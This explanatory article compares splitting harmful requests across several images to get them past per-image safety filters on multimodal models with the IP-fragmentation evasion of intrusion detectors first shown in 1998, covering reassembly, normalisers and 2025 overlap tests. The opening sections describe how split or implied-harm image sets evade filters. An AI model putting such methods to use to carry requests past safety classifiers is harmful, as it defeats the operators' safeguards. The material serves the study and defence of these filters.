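# Harmful requests split across several images, compared with IP fragmentation: does checking each input separately fail where reassembly before inspection succeeds?

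## What does it mean to screen images one at a time?

A multimodal model is an AI model that processes images and text together in one context. Companies that run such models often add a safety filter, a separate classifier that decides whether to allow a request or an answer. When a request contains several images, the filter can check each image separately or check them all as one input. The choice matters when the images are harmful only in combination.

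Suppose someone prints the sentence "The library closes at six today" on six cards, one word to a card, and sends a photo of each card. A check on any one photo finds only one word, such as "library" or "six". A multimodal model that receives all six photos reads the whole sentence. If the sentence were a harmful request, six separate checks could pass it because each would cover only one word.

Network security had a similar problem in the 1990s. Computers send data over the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry an address and some content. The network can cut a packet into fragments, which the receiving computer puts back together. In 1998, Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that intrusion detectors, which watch this traffic for signs of attack, missed attacks in fragments they did not reassemble. Whether image filters fail in the same way depends first on how models and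 filters take in images.

### How a model takes in several images

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. To add images, developers turn them into tokens too. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small open model from the company Zyphra does this. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A smaller network then merges every block of two by two patches into one token in the same format as the text tokens. The encoder processes each image independently. The images are first processed together in the language model, which receives all the image and text tokens in one sequence.

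Inside the language model, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on others in the sequence. In most models it runs one way: a token draws on those before it, so the third image can draw on the first two, and a question at the end can draw on every image. Shapourian and colleagues let image tokens draw on one another in both directions, because the patches of a picture have no natural reading order. For the answer, both designs have the same consequence. The model computes the probability of each new token of the answer as

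P(yᵢ | v₀, …, vₖ, x₀, …, xₗ, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the v's are the tokens of all the images, the x's are the tokens of the user's text and the y's are the answer so far. All the images stand in one list. The model can therefore relate a word on the second card to a word on the fifth much as it relates two words in a typed line, though whether it relates them correctly depends on its training.

That training now covers long inputs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model that takes up to 256,000 tokens of mixed text, images and video, and whose training questions require it to combine evidence from several pages of a document. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for its Claude models, most of these models accept up to 600 images in one API request. They analyse the images jointly, and images from earlier turns stay available in later ones. OpenAI allows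 up to 1,500 images in a request. Six hundred images form 179,700 pairs. Any of these pairs could carry a meaning that neither image has alone, but a filter that checks the images one by one examines none of the pairs.

### Where a filter can sit

Developers also call a safety filter a guardrail. *OmniGuard* (2025), which presents one such filter, defines the job as assessing whether content in any mix of text, images, video and audio complies with a set of safety policies. A developer can run the filter on the request before it reaches the model, or on the model's answer.

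Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 can check the request, the answer or both. Its model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes the trade-off. Filtering the request catches unsafe content before the model responds. Filtering the answer gives the model a chance to handle an unsafe request safely, and blocks only unsafe answers. Using both gives additional security. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests reduced safety violations more than filtering answers did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

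A filter that checks the answer runs after the model has combined the images, so the answer may state in plain words what no single image showed. But an answer can also be short and depend on the request for its meaning. "Yes, the one on the left" is harmless or harmful depending on what the pictures contain. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* accordingly requires the user's request to be included whenever Llama Guard 4 checks an answer.

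Some filters leave the decision to block to the developer. OpenAI offers developers moderation scores for the request and the answer. The model generates its answer as usual, and the developer decides what to do with the scores before showing the answer to anyone. Anthropic instead runs classifiers while the model is writing. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when the classifiers intervene, the answer stops and the developer receives the stop reason "refusal".

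The same word also describes the model's own refusal, which is quite different. Developers train answering models to decline harmful requests, and the model writes its refusal itself after taking in every image and the user's question in one sequence. A filter may have received much less. The user sees no harmful answer in either case, so a test that counts only refusals can credit a filter with refusals the model made. A guardrail can be responsible for anywhere from none to nearly all of the refusals credited to it, the range that gives *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) its title. To find out whether a filter caught a split request, a tester has to record the filter's verdict separately from the model's reply.

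### Three ways to screen

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for the images in a request and f for the filter, which returns "flag" or "pass".

Per-image screening applies a check f to each image separately, computing f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ), and blocks the request if f flags any image. Any text is checked separately.

A composite image is several images pasted onto one canvas. A filter that accepts only one image can then compute f once, on the whole canvas. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, used composites to test commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which they describe as designed for single images. The canvas may have to shrink to fit the filter's input size, and it doesn't include the user's text unless someone adds it.

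Joint screening computes f(x₁, …, xₙ, text). The filter receives every image and the text as one input, as the answering model does.

Per-image screening decides whether to allow a request using only the n separate verdicts on its images, so it treats two requests with the same verdicts alike, whatever the images mean together. If every image in a harmful request is harmless alone, a flawless single-image filter passes all of them, and the request goes through. The filter can flag such a request only by mistaking a harmless image for a harmful one, so making it more accurate would make it catch fewer of these requests.

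False alarms also become more likely as the number of images grows. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless images and its errors are independent, it blocks a harmless request of n images with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five images and 18% for twenty. An operator who lowers the filter's threshold to try to catch split requests will also block more harmless long documents and photo albums.

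Screening images together requires a filter that accepts several at once, and some filters do not. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's earlier image filter, accepts only one. When Meta compared it with Llama Guard 4 on requests with several images, it gave the older filter only the last image. Llama Guard 4 places images and text in one token sequence, and most of the multi-image examples in its training data had two to five images. Meta tested it mostly on prompts with a few images, most often three, and warns that its performance may vary with many more. Anthropic and OpenAI accept hundreds of images per request, far more than most of Meta's test prompts contained.

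f also covers different things in different products. Meta did not design Llama Guard 4 to classify images without text. OpenAI's moderation model accepts images alone, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories of harm, seven of which, including hate, harassment and advice on illicit acts, apply only to text. The model returns a score of zero in those seven categories for any request made up only of images, even if the images are combined on one canvas.

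### Literal splitting and implied harm

Literal splitting means cutting a text or picture into pieces that someone can put back together mechanically. The library cards are an example. A mildly harmful one is the note "Nobody wants you here", with one word on each of four cards. No single card is unkind, but any filter that can read a sentence could detect the insult once the cards are in order.

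Implied harm is harm that no single image shows and that a viewer infers from the relation between the images. For example, a school football team would probably feel mocked if a photograph of them were followed by a photograph of some snails. Joining the photographs on one canvas would not put the insult in the picture, because the canvas would still show only a football team and some snails. The viewer has to compare the two, and to know that snails are slow and that footballers don't want to be.

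Lv and colleagues formally define implied harm. They call an image safe if it complies with community safety guidelines when viewed on its own, and they study sets of such images that become harmful in combination. A filter for these cases has to combine cues from different images. It also has to ignore irrelevant connections, since a viewer looking for a story can find one in almost any two photographs.

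Whether a request is harmful can depend on its text and image together. The question "Where can I get one of these?" is harmless beside a picture of a bicycle but less so beside a picture of an illegal firework. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card*, the company optimised that filter to detect harmful prompts that combine text and an image. Hateful memes work similarly, pairing an ordinary caption with an ordinary photograph. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a new filter and compares it with others, found these memes the hardest kind of image for every filter it tested.

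The benchmark in *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of harm. It sorts 2,676 test requests, each with two to four images, by nine relations between the images. One relation, "complementarity", covers a single picture cut into tiles, which is literal splitting. Most of the others are closer to implied harm. In "temporal jump", for instance, two images show the beginning and end of an event, and the middle is missing. A few cases are hard to classify as either kind. "Decomposition" spreads a harmful aim over several innocent-looking questions, so the pieces are explicit, but fitting them together requires some understanding of their purpose.

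A rough test is to join the pieces mechanically and check whether the harm is now written or pictured in the result. If it is, a filter that works well on a single text or picture can detect it. If the harm is only implied, joining the pieces doesn't help, because the filter still has to infer what the images mean together.

### What the tests count

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A filter that flags 40 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones has a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Judging a filter takes both figures, because one that flags everything has perfect recall. Ordinary traffic is mostly harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can mean many harmless requests are flagged. At 5%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 50,000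 of them.

Some studies report the same information in another form. Lv and colleagues give recall separately for unsafe and safe cases, and a recall of 95% on safe cases is a false-positive rate of 5%. They also give accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, which can make a weak filter look better than it is. Their main test set has 287 safe and 287 unsafe cases, so a filter that passed everything would still be 50% accurate. Recall also depends on whether the filter checked requests or answers. Meta's published recall figures for Llama Guard 4 come from checks on answers, so they do not measure how often it would stop a request.

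The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer. It can describe a model alone or a model together with its filter. If a filter with 40% recall screens 100 harmful requests, 60 reach the model. If the model answers half of those harmfully, the attack success rate of the whole system is 30%. A model with no filter could have the same rate if it declined more often, so the rate alone does not show how many requests the filter blocked and how many the model declined.

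Chen and colleagues use a classifier to decide which answers count as harmful, then sort the remaining answers into four groups. The model either refuses and correctly states what is wrong with the request, refuses briefly without giving a reason, replies with harmless generalities, or misunderstands the request. All four kinds of answer lower the attack success rate equally. A model that cannot connect the images may therefore score as well as one that connects them and declines, and its score could get worse as it gets better at reasoning across images.

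## What did Ptacek and Newsham show about fragmented packets in 1998?

A multimodal model may fail to connect the images in a request. Reassembling a fragmented packet is easier for the computer that receives it, because every fragment is labelled with its exact position in the original. An attacker could therefore rely on the target computer to reassemble an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested whether intrusion detectors monitoring the same traffic would also recognise the attack, and none of the four products they tried did.

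### How a computer cuts and rebuilds a packet

Every network link limits the size of the packets it carries. When a packet is too large for the next link, a router can split it into fragments that fit. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) specifies how to split packets and how the receiving computer reassembles them.

A packet starts with a header, which holds the addresses and other delivery information. Three of the header's fields are used for fragmentation. The identification field holds a number that all fragments of one packet share. The fragment offset gives the position of a fragment's data in the original packet, in units of 8 bytes. The "more fragments" flag is 1 on every fragment except the last, where it is 0.

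Suppose a packet of 1,500 bytes, 20 of header and 1,480 of data, has to cross a link that carries packets of at most 576 bytes. Each fragment needs its own 20-byte header, which leaves 556 bytes for data. The data must be split at multiples of 8 bytes, so the router puts 552 bytes in the first fragment, 552 in the second and the remaining 376 in the third. The fragments' offsets, counted in units of 8 bytes, are 0, 69 and 138.

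The receiving computer groups fragments that have the same sender, destination, protocol and identification number. It copies each fragment's data into a buffer, at the position the offset gives, so the fragments can arrive in any order. It can work out the total length from the last fragment, which here gives 138 × 8 + 376 = 1,480 bytes. Once the buffer has no gaps, the computer passes the data to the next layer of software. If some fragments haven't arrived when a timer runs out, the computer discards the others.

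A sender can also fragment its own packets into pieces far smaller than any link requires. Every piece but the last must hold at least 8 bytes of data.

Ziemba, Reed and Traina had already described fragmentation attacks on packet filters in *Security Considerations for IP Fragment Filtering* (1995). A packet filter is a set of rules that a router applies to a packet's header to decide whether to let it through. TCP, the protocol that carries web traffic, puts its own header at the start of the packet's data. Filters generally checked only the first fragment. If that fragment held just 8 bytes of data, the part of the TCP header that marks a new connection fell into the second fragment, which the filter did not check. Routers could prevent this by dropping any TCP fragment with an offset of 1, because normal traffic contains none. That rule is not enough for an intrusion detector, which searches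 the packet's content as well as its header, so a cut almost anywhere can matter.

### The example request

Ptacek and Newsham's test attack was the text "GET /cgi-bin/phf?". This is a request for a web server to run PHF, a program that attackers could exploit to gain access to the server. Most detectors at the time searched traffic for signatures, pieces of text that indicate an attack.

Without a header, cutting the 17-character text every 8 bytes gives "GET /cgi", "-bin/phf" and "?". In a real packet, the TCP header comes first and shifts the cuts. With a 20-byte header, the shortest TCP allows, the fragments are as follows.

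| Fragment | Offset | More fragments | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | TCP header, bytes 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | TCP header, bytes 9 to 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | TCP header, bytes 17 to 20, then "GET " |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | "/cgi-bin" |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | "/phf?" |

A detector that searches each fragment separately for "/cgi-bin/phf" finds nothing, because no fragment contains all of it. The web server rebuilds the packet and reads the whole request. A search for "phf" alone would succeed here, because one fragment contains all three letters. But such a short signature also matches harmless text, and 8-byte fragments split every signature longer than 8 characters.

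### Two general problems

Ptacek and Newsham said that a detector must reassemble the fragments, but they argued that this would leave two deeper problems with detectors unsolved.

One problem is that the traffic does not contain enough information. A detector reads copies of packets as they pass some point on the network, but it has to predict what the receiving computer will do with them, which determines whether they amount to an attack. The computer may never get a packet that the detector has read, or it may reject the packet as invalid or drop it because it has run out of memory. Wrong predictions lead to two kinds of error.

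In insertion, the detector accepts data that the receiver rejects. An attacker might send the request one letter at a time and mix in extra packets that the server will discard. In Ptacek and Newsham's example, the server reads "phf", while the detector reads a long file name that begins "pleasedontdetect". The detector's search for "phf" fails because other letters now separate the p, h and f. One way to get an extra packet past the detector but not to the server is to use the time-to-live field, a counter that every router lowers by at least one. A router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so if the detector is several routers away from the server, the packet can pass the detector and expire before it reaches the server.

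In evasion, the receiver accepts data that the detector rejects or misses. If the detector wrongly drops some of a request's packets, it may be left with "GET /gin/f", which matches no signature. Fragmentation evades any detector that does not reassemble packets, because only the server gets the complete request.

A detector is open to insertion if it accepts packets the receiver rejects, and to evasion if it rejects packets the receiver accepts. To avoid both, it must accept exactly what the receiver accepts. Sometimes better programming is enough. For example, every packet carries a checksum, a number computed from its contents that reveals damage in transit, and a detector can verify it just as the receiver does. In other cases, the packet doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether the receiver will accept it. Ptacek and Newsham listed nine of these ambiguities, of which six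 depend on the receiver's operating system, two on the layout of the network and one on the receiver's settings.

The other general problem is that a passive detector fails open. It only reads copies of the traffic, so if it crashes or falls behind, the traffic continues and an attacker can proceed undetected. A good firewall fails closed, because all traffic has to go through it and a crash cuts the network off, leaving it protected.

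### When fragments overlap

A fragment's label gives the position of its data, but it doesn't determine which data a computer keeps when two fragments put different data in the same position. Suppose a fragment arrives with offset 1 and the text " is shut", followed by one with offset 0 and the text "The shop is open". Each half of the longer text is 8 bytes long, so its second half overlaps the first fragment. Two computers can both place the fragments correctly, yet one that keeps the data it received first reads "The shop is shut", while one that replaces old data with new reads "The shop is open".

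Ptacek and Newsham found that operating systems differed on this point. In a forward overlap, as in the example, the new fragment starts at an earlier position in the packet than the old fragment and overlaps its beginning.

| Operating system | Data it keeps when IP fragments overlap |
|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | Always the old data |
| Solaris 2.6 | Always the old data |
| 4.4BSD | The new data in a forward overlap |
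| Linux | The new data in a forward overlap |
| HP-UX 9.01 | The new data in a forward overlap |
| Irix 5.3 | The new data in a forward overlap |

The specification did little to prevent this. Postel's sample procedure always keeps the copy that arrived most recently, but it was only an example, and Ziemba and colleagues pointed out that no standard required computers to handle overlaps safely. Solaris 2.6 even followed two different rules, always keeping the old data when IP fragments overlapped but keeping the new data in a forward overlap between TCP segments, the numbered pieces into which TCP divides a longer stream.

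A detector can therefore reassemble every packet and still inspect the wrong text. If an attacker knows that the server runs Linux and that the detector resolves overlaps as Windows does, they can send fragments that the server reassembles into an attack and the detector reassembles into a harmless request. To prevent this, the detector needs an up-to-date record of the operating system of every computer it protects and of how each system resolves overlaps. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) reports that these rules have since changed and are more complex than researchers first thought.

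### The tests

Ptacek and Newsham tested four products. RealSecure, NetRanger and SessionWall-3 were complete intrusion detectors, while Network Flight Recorder (NFR) was a programmable monitor that customers could use to build one. In each test, they sent packets to a target computer running FreeBSD 2.2, a version of the BSD operating system, and checked whether the product reported a PHF attack. As a control, a program on the target printed whatever text arrived. If the complete request appeared, the detector should have reported it.

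Two baseline tests established that each product was working and could recognise the attack. Seven more tests used fragments.

| Test | How the request travelled | Products that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | In one TCP segment | 4 of 4 |
| Baseline 2 | One character per TCP segment, in order | 4 of 4 |
| Fragments 1 | 8-byte fragments, in order | 0 of 4 |
| Fragments 2 | 24-byte fragments, in order | 0 of 4 |
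| Fragments 3 | 8-byte fragments, one out of order | 0 of 4 |
| Fragments 4 | 8-byte fragments, one sent twice | 0 of 4 |
| Fragments 5 | 8-byte fragments, all out of order, one sent twice | 0 of 4 |
| Fragments 6 | 8-byte fragments, the last one sent first | 0 of 4 |
| Fragments 7 | Overlapping fragments that restore an altered word | 0 of 3 |

Ptacek and Newsham did not run the overlap test on NetRanger, which they could reach only over the internet, with the help of an organisation that already used it. The products missed the attack in all 27 remaining runs with fragments. After a miss, the testers restarted the product and repeated the test several times. They also reran the baseline before recording a failure, so a crashed or badly configured detector is an unlikely explanation.

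The 27 misses are not independent findings, because a product that cannot handle a few fragments in the right order will also fail when they are shuffled, duplicated or overlapping. The simplest test therefore provided most of the information. The other six could have separated good reassembly from bad only if some product had passed the simplest one. The overlap test revealed nothing about how the detectors resolved overlaps, since none of them could handle even ordered fragments. The argument that overlaps are dangerous depends on the differences between operating systems.

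The second baseline is the most informative comparison because it used the same attack and target as the fragment tests but split the request at a different layer. It split the request into 17 pieces, more than any fragment test did, and all four products caught it. The vendors had evidently foreseen that an attack might be spread over several packets, and had written software to join the text of successive TCP segments. They had not done the same one layer down, where IP splits a single packet into fragments.

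Even at the TCP layer, reassembly was unreliable. According to the results table, only NFR still detected the attack when one of the one-character segments arrived out of order. When all the segments arrived in random order, all three products tested missed it. For overlapping TCP segments, the table lists SessionWall-3 and NFR as detecting the attack, but the product descriptions present both as reassembling overlaps differently from the target and therefore open to evasion.

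The result for 24-byte fragments needs a different explanation from the 8-byte result. With a 20-byte TCP header, the first fragment ends after "GET " and the second contains all of "/cgi-bin/phf?". A plain search of the second fragment would have found the signature, yet all four products missed it. A likely reason is that the port number, which indicates what kind of service a packet is for, is in the TCP header. Only the first fragment carries it, as Bonica, Baker and colleagues (2020) explain in *IP Fragmentation Considered Fragile*. A detector that looks for PHF only in web traffic cannot identify the second fragment as web traffic unless it connects the two. Splitting a packet can therefore hide an attack even when the signature stays whole, by separating the signature from the information needed to interpret it.

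NFR failed in a different way. Because its source code was public, Ptacek and Newsham could check separately whether it reassembled fragments, and they found that it could rebuild a fragmented packet of UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP. But it could not match patterns in a TCP stream that arrived in fragments, so it missed attacks in fragmented web requests.

Other tests in the series show the trade-off between insertion and evasion. RealSecure and NFR reported attacks in segments with false checksums, which the target had discarded. SessionWall-3 was stricter and correctly ignored those segments. But it also ignored text in the opening packet of a connection, which TCP permits and the target accepted, so it missed an attack that RealSecure and NFR both caught.

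### Memory and timeouts

A detector that reassembles packets has to store fragments until the rest arrive, which an attacker can exploit by sending packets that are never complete. Postel calculated the memory needed by multiplying the data rate by the time the computer waits. The recommended initial wait was 15 seconds. On a network that carries 10 megabits per second, as Ptacek and Newsham's laboratory network did, a flood of incomplete packets could fill 150 megabits, or about 19 megabytes, before the first timers ran out. In the sample procedure, a fragment with a high time-to-live value extends the wait, up to 255 seconds. With a 255-second wait, the same flood would fill about 320 megabytes.

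The receiving computer has the same weakness, but a detector is more vulnerable because it has to reassemble packets for every computer on the network, not just those addressed to one. Processing time is limited too. Many systems kept fragments in an ordered list and searched it for each new arrival, so a stream of very small fragments made them do the most work possible.

Discarding old fragments frees memory, but it again lets the detector and receiver disagree about which packets are complete. If the detector discards fragments sooner than the receiver does, an attacker can send some of a packet's fragments, wait until the detector has discarded them, and then send the rest. The receiver completes the packet and the detector does not, which is an evasion. If the detector keeps fragments longer than the receiver does, it may complete a packet that the receiver has discarded, which is an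 insertion. Operating systems kept fragments for different lengths of time, so no single timeout was right for a whole network.

Ptacek and Newsham described a similar attack on TCP connections, which can stay open indefinitely without carrying data. Because a detector cannot keep a record of every idle connection forever, an attacker can send part of a request, wait until the detector drops its record, and then continue. Ptacek and Newsham called this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which Robert Redford gets past an alarm system in a similar way. An attacker who doesn't want to wait can open enough meaningless connections to make the detector drop its older records early.

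The published tests did not include memory exhaustion or waiting out a timeout. The argument that both would work is based on how the systems worked, but it is a strong one, because any detector has finite memory and must eventually discard stored data.

### Paxson's parallel work

Vern Paxson, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reached many of the same conclusions while building a detector named Bro. He presented it at a security conference in January 1998, the same month Ptacek and Newsham's paper appeared. They acknowledged the overlap and credited Paxson with several attacks they had not found themselves.

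Paxson (1997), in *Attacks on the monitor*, divided attacks on a detector into three kinds. Overload attacks send more traffic than it can process, crash attacks stop it, and subterfuge attacks mislead it about what the traffic means. Paxson knew of almost no earlier literature on attacks aimed at intrusion detectors. But Paxson's *Subterfuge attacks* (1997) notes that people who worked on firewalls knew well that fragmentation could be used against monitors that do not reassemble packets. Ptacek and Newsham added a systematic account of how a detector and a receiver can come to treat the same packets differently, and they tested products that companies were buying.

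Paxson also ranked the ways of searching a TCP connection by how easily an attacker can defeat them. Searching each packet separately is the easiest to defeat, and it misses text split across packets even by accident. Remembering recent text helps until a packet goes missing or arrives out of order. Full reassembly handles both problems, but an attacker can still send two versions of the same data and arrange for only one to reach the receiver. Bro therefore compared any repeated data with the original and raised an alarm if they differed.

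Bro could not avoid failing open, but Paxson limited the damage. After a crash, a simpler program kept recording the traffic, so an intruder could escape detection at the time but would still leave a record. Paxson also had Bro report how many packets it had dropped so that operators could tell when it was overloaded.

One response to ambiguity is to raise an alarm over conflicting data, which requires no knowledge of the receiver. Ptacek and Newsham considered connections made up entirely of overlapping segments "almost certainly attacks". Less extreme overlaps were a weaker sign of attack. In a message to a security mailing list, *Re: Snort exploits* (2002), Paxson wrote that the overlaps Bro detected in real traffic were nearly always harmless. They came from faulty TCP software, and alerting on them produced a high rate of false positives.

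## Did reassembling packets before inspection solve the problem?

Reassembly solved the problem for ordinary fragments. The five fragments of the PHF request hold 8, 8, 8, 8 and 5 bytes of data. A detector that places each piece at its offset gets the same 37 bytes that the server rebuilds: the 20-byte TCP header and the 17 characters of "GET /cgi-bin/phf?". The port number and the text are together again, so the detector can tell that this is web traffic, and the unchanged signature "/cgi-bin/phf" matches.

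Version 2 of Snort, a widely used open-source detector, reassembles fragments before it runs its detection rules and runs no rules on fragments it cannot reassemble, according to Cisco's *The IP Defragmentation Preprocessor*. Skipping those fragments is safe only if the receiving computer cannot reassemble them either. Olney (2008) explained in *Reassembled packets from Frag3 and Stream5* that Snort feeds each rebuilt packet back into an early stage of its processing, so the rules apply to it as they would to any other packet. Olney considered the extra load "entirely acceptable" because it stopped trivial evasions.

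Overlapping fragments are harder because the detector also needs information about which data the receiver will keep. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, concluded that no amount of careful programming could supply this information. It has to come from another source, or someone has to remove the conflict between the fragments first.

### Rewriting the traffic

Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that all incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the detector and the receiving computers. The normaliser reassembles fragmented packets and forwards them whole, or splits them again without overlaps if the internal network requires smaller packets. This leaves only one version of the data, so the detector no longer has to predict which version the server will keep.

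The same device can remove other ambiguities, for example by raising a low time-to-live value so that a packet cannot expire between the detector and the server. Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field and identified 73 such changes. Their program, norm, could make 54 of them.

Some of these changes disrupt useful network functions. Traceroute, a tool for finding network faults, sends packets that are meant to expire along the way, so it stops working properly if the normaliser raises their time-to-live. Raising it can also keep packets from ever expiring if a routing error sends them in a loop through the normaliser. Reassembling fragments is one of the less disruptive changes, since routers are already allowed to do it.

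A normaliser, like a detector, needs memory for incomplete packets. If a passive detector discards old fragments to free memory, the server may still complete the packet, but fragments discarded by a normaliser never reach the server. Handley and colleagues therefore limited the memory for fragments and dropped the oldest when it was full. Fragments of one packet tend to arrive close together, so an attacker would need a very fast flood to push out legitimate ones. Losing an occasional packet is also harmless, because IP doesn't guarantee delivery. However, attackers may be able to cut off a site's legitimate connections by overloading a device that fails closed.

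To test norm's speed, Handley and colleagues ran it on recorded traffic held in the memory of a PC that cost less than $1,000. It processed 101,000 packets a second, or 397 megabits per second. They then cut the packets into about 3 million fragments with an average size of 36 bytes. When they shuffled the fragments over intervals of 100 packets, norm could take in 86 megabits per second, which fell to 41 with intervals of 2,000 packets. Their intended site had a link of 100 megabits per second in each direction, so norm could handle its normal traffic but would have to drop some packets in a severe flood of fragments.

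Reassembly became harder as networks got faster. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi noted that industry standards required inspection devices to track a million connections. They considered the memory and processing needed for reassembly and normalisation to be an obstacle at speeds above 10 gigabits per second, and proposed looking for signs of evasion without reassembling everything.

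A normaliser cannot remove every ambiguity, because some depend on the program that receives the data. TCP lets a sender mark a character as urgent. If the text is "robot" and the mark points to the "b", one program may receive "robot" and another "root", depending on a setting the normaliser has no access to. A detector can handle this by analysing both versions, since the setting normally stays the same throughout a connection. That method becomes impractical when every new packet adds another choice. Four letters with two versions each make 16 possible texts, and forty make about a trillion.

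### Learning how each computer behaves

Another option is to leave the traffic unchanged and tell the detector how each receiver handles packets. In active mapping, a program sends test packets to the computers on a network, builds a profile of how each one handles them, and maps the network between them. The detector then uses the receiver's profile to interpret the packets. This adds little work while the detector is running, but someone has to keep the profiles current. Handley and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could maintain such a database for a large site. They also pointed out that the detector would need a working model of every system listed in it.

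Snort took a simpler route. Its creator, Roesch (2004), announced in *Frag3 in CVS HEAD* an experimental module with "target-based" reassembly, which imitates the operating system of the computer that will receive the packet. The operator assigns each IP address a reassembly policy, a set of rules for choosing between overlapping fragments. Cisco's *Target-Based Defragmentation Policies* explains that operating systems base this choice on the order in which the fragments arrive, their offsets, and where they begin and end relative to one another, but weigh these factors differently. The operator can also set timeouts. After someone published a way to evade Snort, mwatchinski (2006) of Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, replied in *Verified evasion in Snort* with a configuration that closed the gap by matching the receiver's timeout.

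Suricata, another open-source detector, also lets operators choose a policy for each address. Both products took their policies from operating-system tests that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007. Zeek, formerly Paxson's Bro, instead applies one policy to every receiver and can raise an alert when overlapping data conflict. Such alerts are hard to act on. When a user received one from Snort, Roesch (2006), in *frag3*, replied that it might be a classic evasion attempt but was "way more likely" a misconfigured file server.

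Per-host policies depend on an accurate list matching addresses to operating systems. *Overlapping data in network protocols* points out that a large organisation may have hundreds of computers or more, that their addresses can change, and that several operating systems may share one address. Software can identify many operating systems from their traffic, but the policy for each one must also be correct.

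### Forbidding overlaps

*Handling of Overlapping IPv6 Fragments* (Krishnan, 2009) changed the specification of IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, to ban overlaps altogether. Senders must not create overlapping fragments, and a receiver that finds one must discard the whole packet, including any fragments still on their way. The 2017 revision of IPv6 kept the ban but exempts exact duplicates, as FreeBSD developers noted when they updated their code. Duplicates cause no ambiguity because both copies contain the same data.

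If every receiver obeyed the ban on overlapping IPv6 fragments, a detector could discard the same packets and would not need to know which operating system each receiver runs. Sixteen years after the ban, receivers still obeyed it only partly. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, tested general-purpose operating systems and several small network programs, mostly for embedded devices. Four of the small programs complied fully, but only because they ignored every fragmented IPv6 packet in the tests, overlapping or not. Windows, Linux and the BSD systems ignored about 80% of the test cases but still rebuilt some packets they should have discarded. Solaris ignored fewer of the test cases.

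### How closely detectors matched receivers in 2025

*Overlapping data in network protocols* (April 2025) tested whether current detectors and current operating systems handled overlapping data the same way. The paper reported no known earlier work since 1998 that had checked this.

Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways. They can cover exactly the same positions. If they start or end together, the piece that arrives later can be longer or shorter. One piece can lie strictly inside the other, and either may arrive first. They can also overlap only partially, with the later piece extending past the left or right end of the earlier one.

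The researchers sent all nine types of overlap to four families of operating systems, Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD. They used echo messages, which a computer answers by returning the data it received, so the reply showed which pieces it had kept. They sent the same overlaps to three detectors, Suricata, Snort and Zeek, configured with rules that reported which version of the data each had read. For Suricata and Snort, they selected the policy meant for each operating system. This gave 36 comparisons for every detector and protocol.

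| Protocol | Detector | Mismatches out of 36 | Evasion possible against | Insertion possible against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | Suricata | 8 (22%) | BSD | All four families |
| IPv4 | Snort | 4 (11%) | None | Windows, Linux |
| IPv4 | Zeek | 9 (25%) | BSD | All four families |
| IPv6 | Suricata | 9 (25%) | None | All four families |
| IPv6 | Snort | 6 (17%) | None | Windows, Linux, BSD |
| IPv6 | Zeek | 28 (78%) | All four families | All four families |
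| TCP | Suricata | 1 (3%) | Solaris | Solaris |
| TCP | Snort | 1 (3%) | Solaris | Solaris |
| TCP | Zeek | 11 (31%) | Linux, Solaris, BSD | Linux, Solaris, BSD |

If the detector rebuilds a packet that the receiver discards, an attacker can use the mismatch only for insertion. In the reverse case, only evasion is possible. If both rebuild the packet but keep different data, either attack is possible. An attacker could use insertion to waste analysts' time with false alarms or to exploit a bug in the detector.

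Snort allowed no evasion through overlapping IP fragments against any of the four families. Suricata allowed IP evasion only with IPv4 and only against BSD. All of Snort's IPv4 mismatches were insertions, in which Snort rebuilt packets that Windows or Linux now discards. Insertions may still be harmful. Ptacek and Newsham had used insertion to hide an attack, and the 2025 tests did not examine whether anyone could exploit these mismatches in the same way.

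The TCP results are the best evidence for per-host policies. Suricata and Snort each reassembled the data differently from the receiver in only one case out of 36, while Zeek, with its single policy, did so in 11. Zeek always keeps the oldest TCP data, as Windows does, so the two matched on every overlap. The other operating system families follow different rules. Zeek also kept the oldest data in every IPv6 test, and it matched FreeBSD on only two of the nine overlap types.

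TCP policies had changed little since 2007, so the old tests still described them well. But Windows and Linux had both changed their IPv4 rules since Novak's tests in 2005, so detectors that had carefully copied the earlier behaviour no longer matched those systems.

The percentages are shares of overlap types, not the chance that an attack succeeds. An attacker needs only one type that works, but must know which systems are in use to choose it. The attacker must also be able to construct packets that remain valid under either interpretation if both sides rebuild them. These tests found no type that allowed IP evasion against a correctly configured Snort, whereas in 1998 splitting the request into ordered fragments was enough to defeat every product tested.

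### Three overlapping pieces

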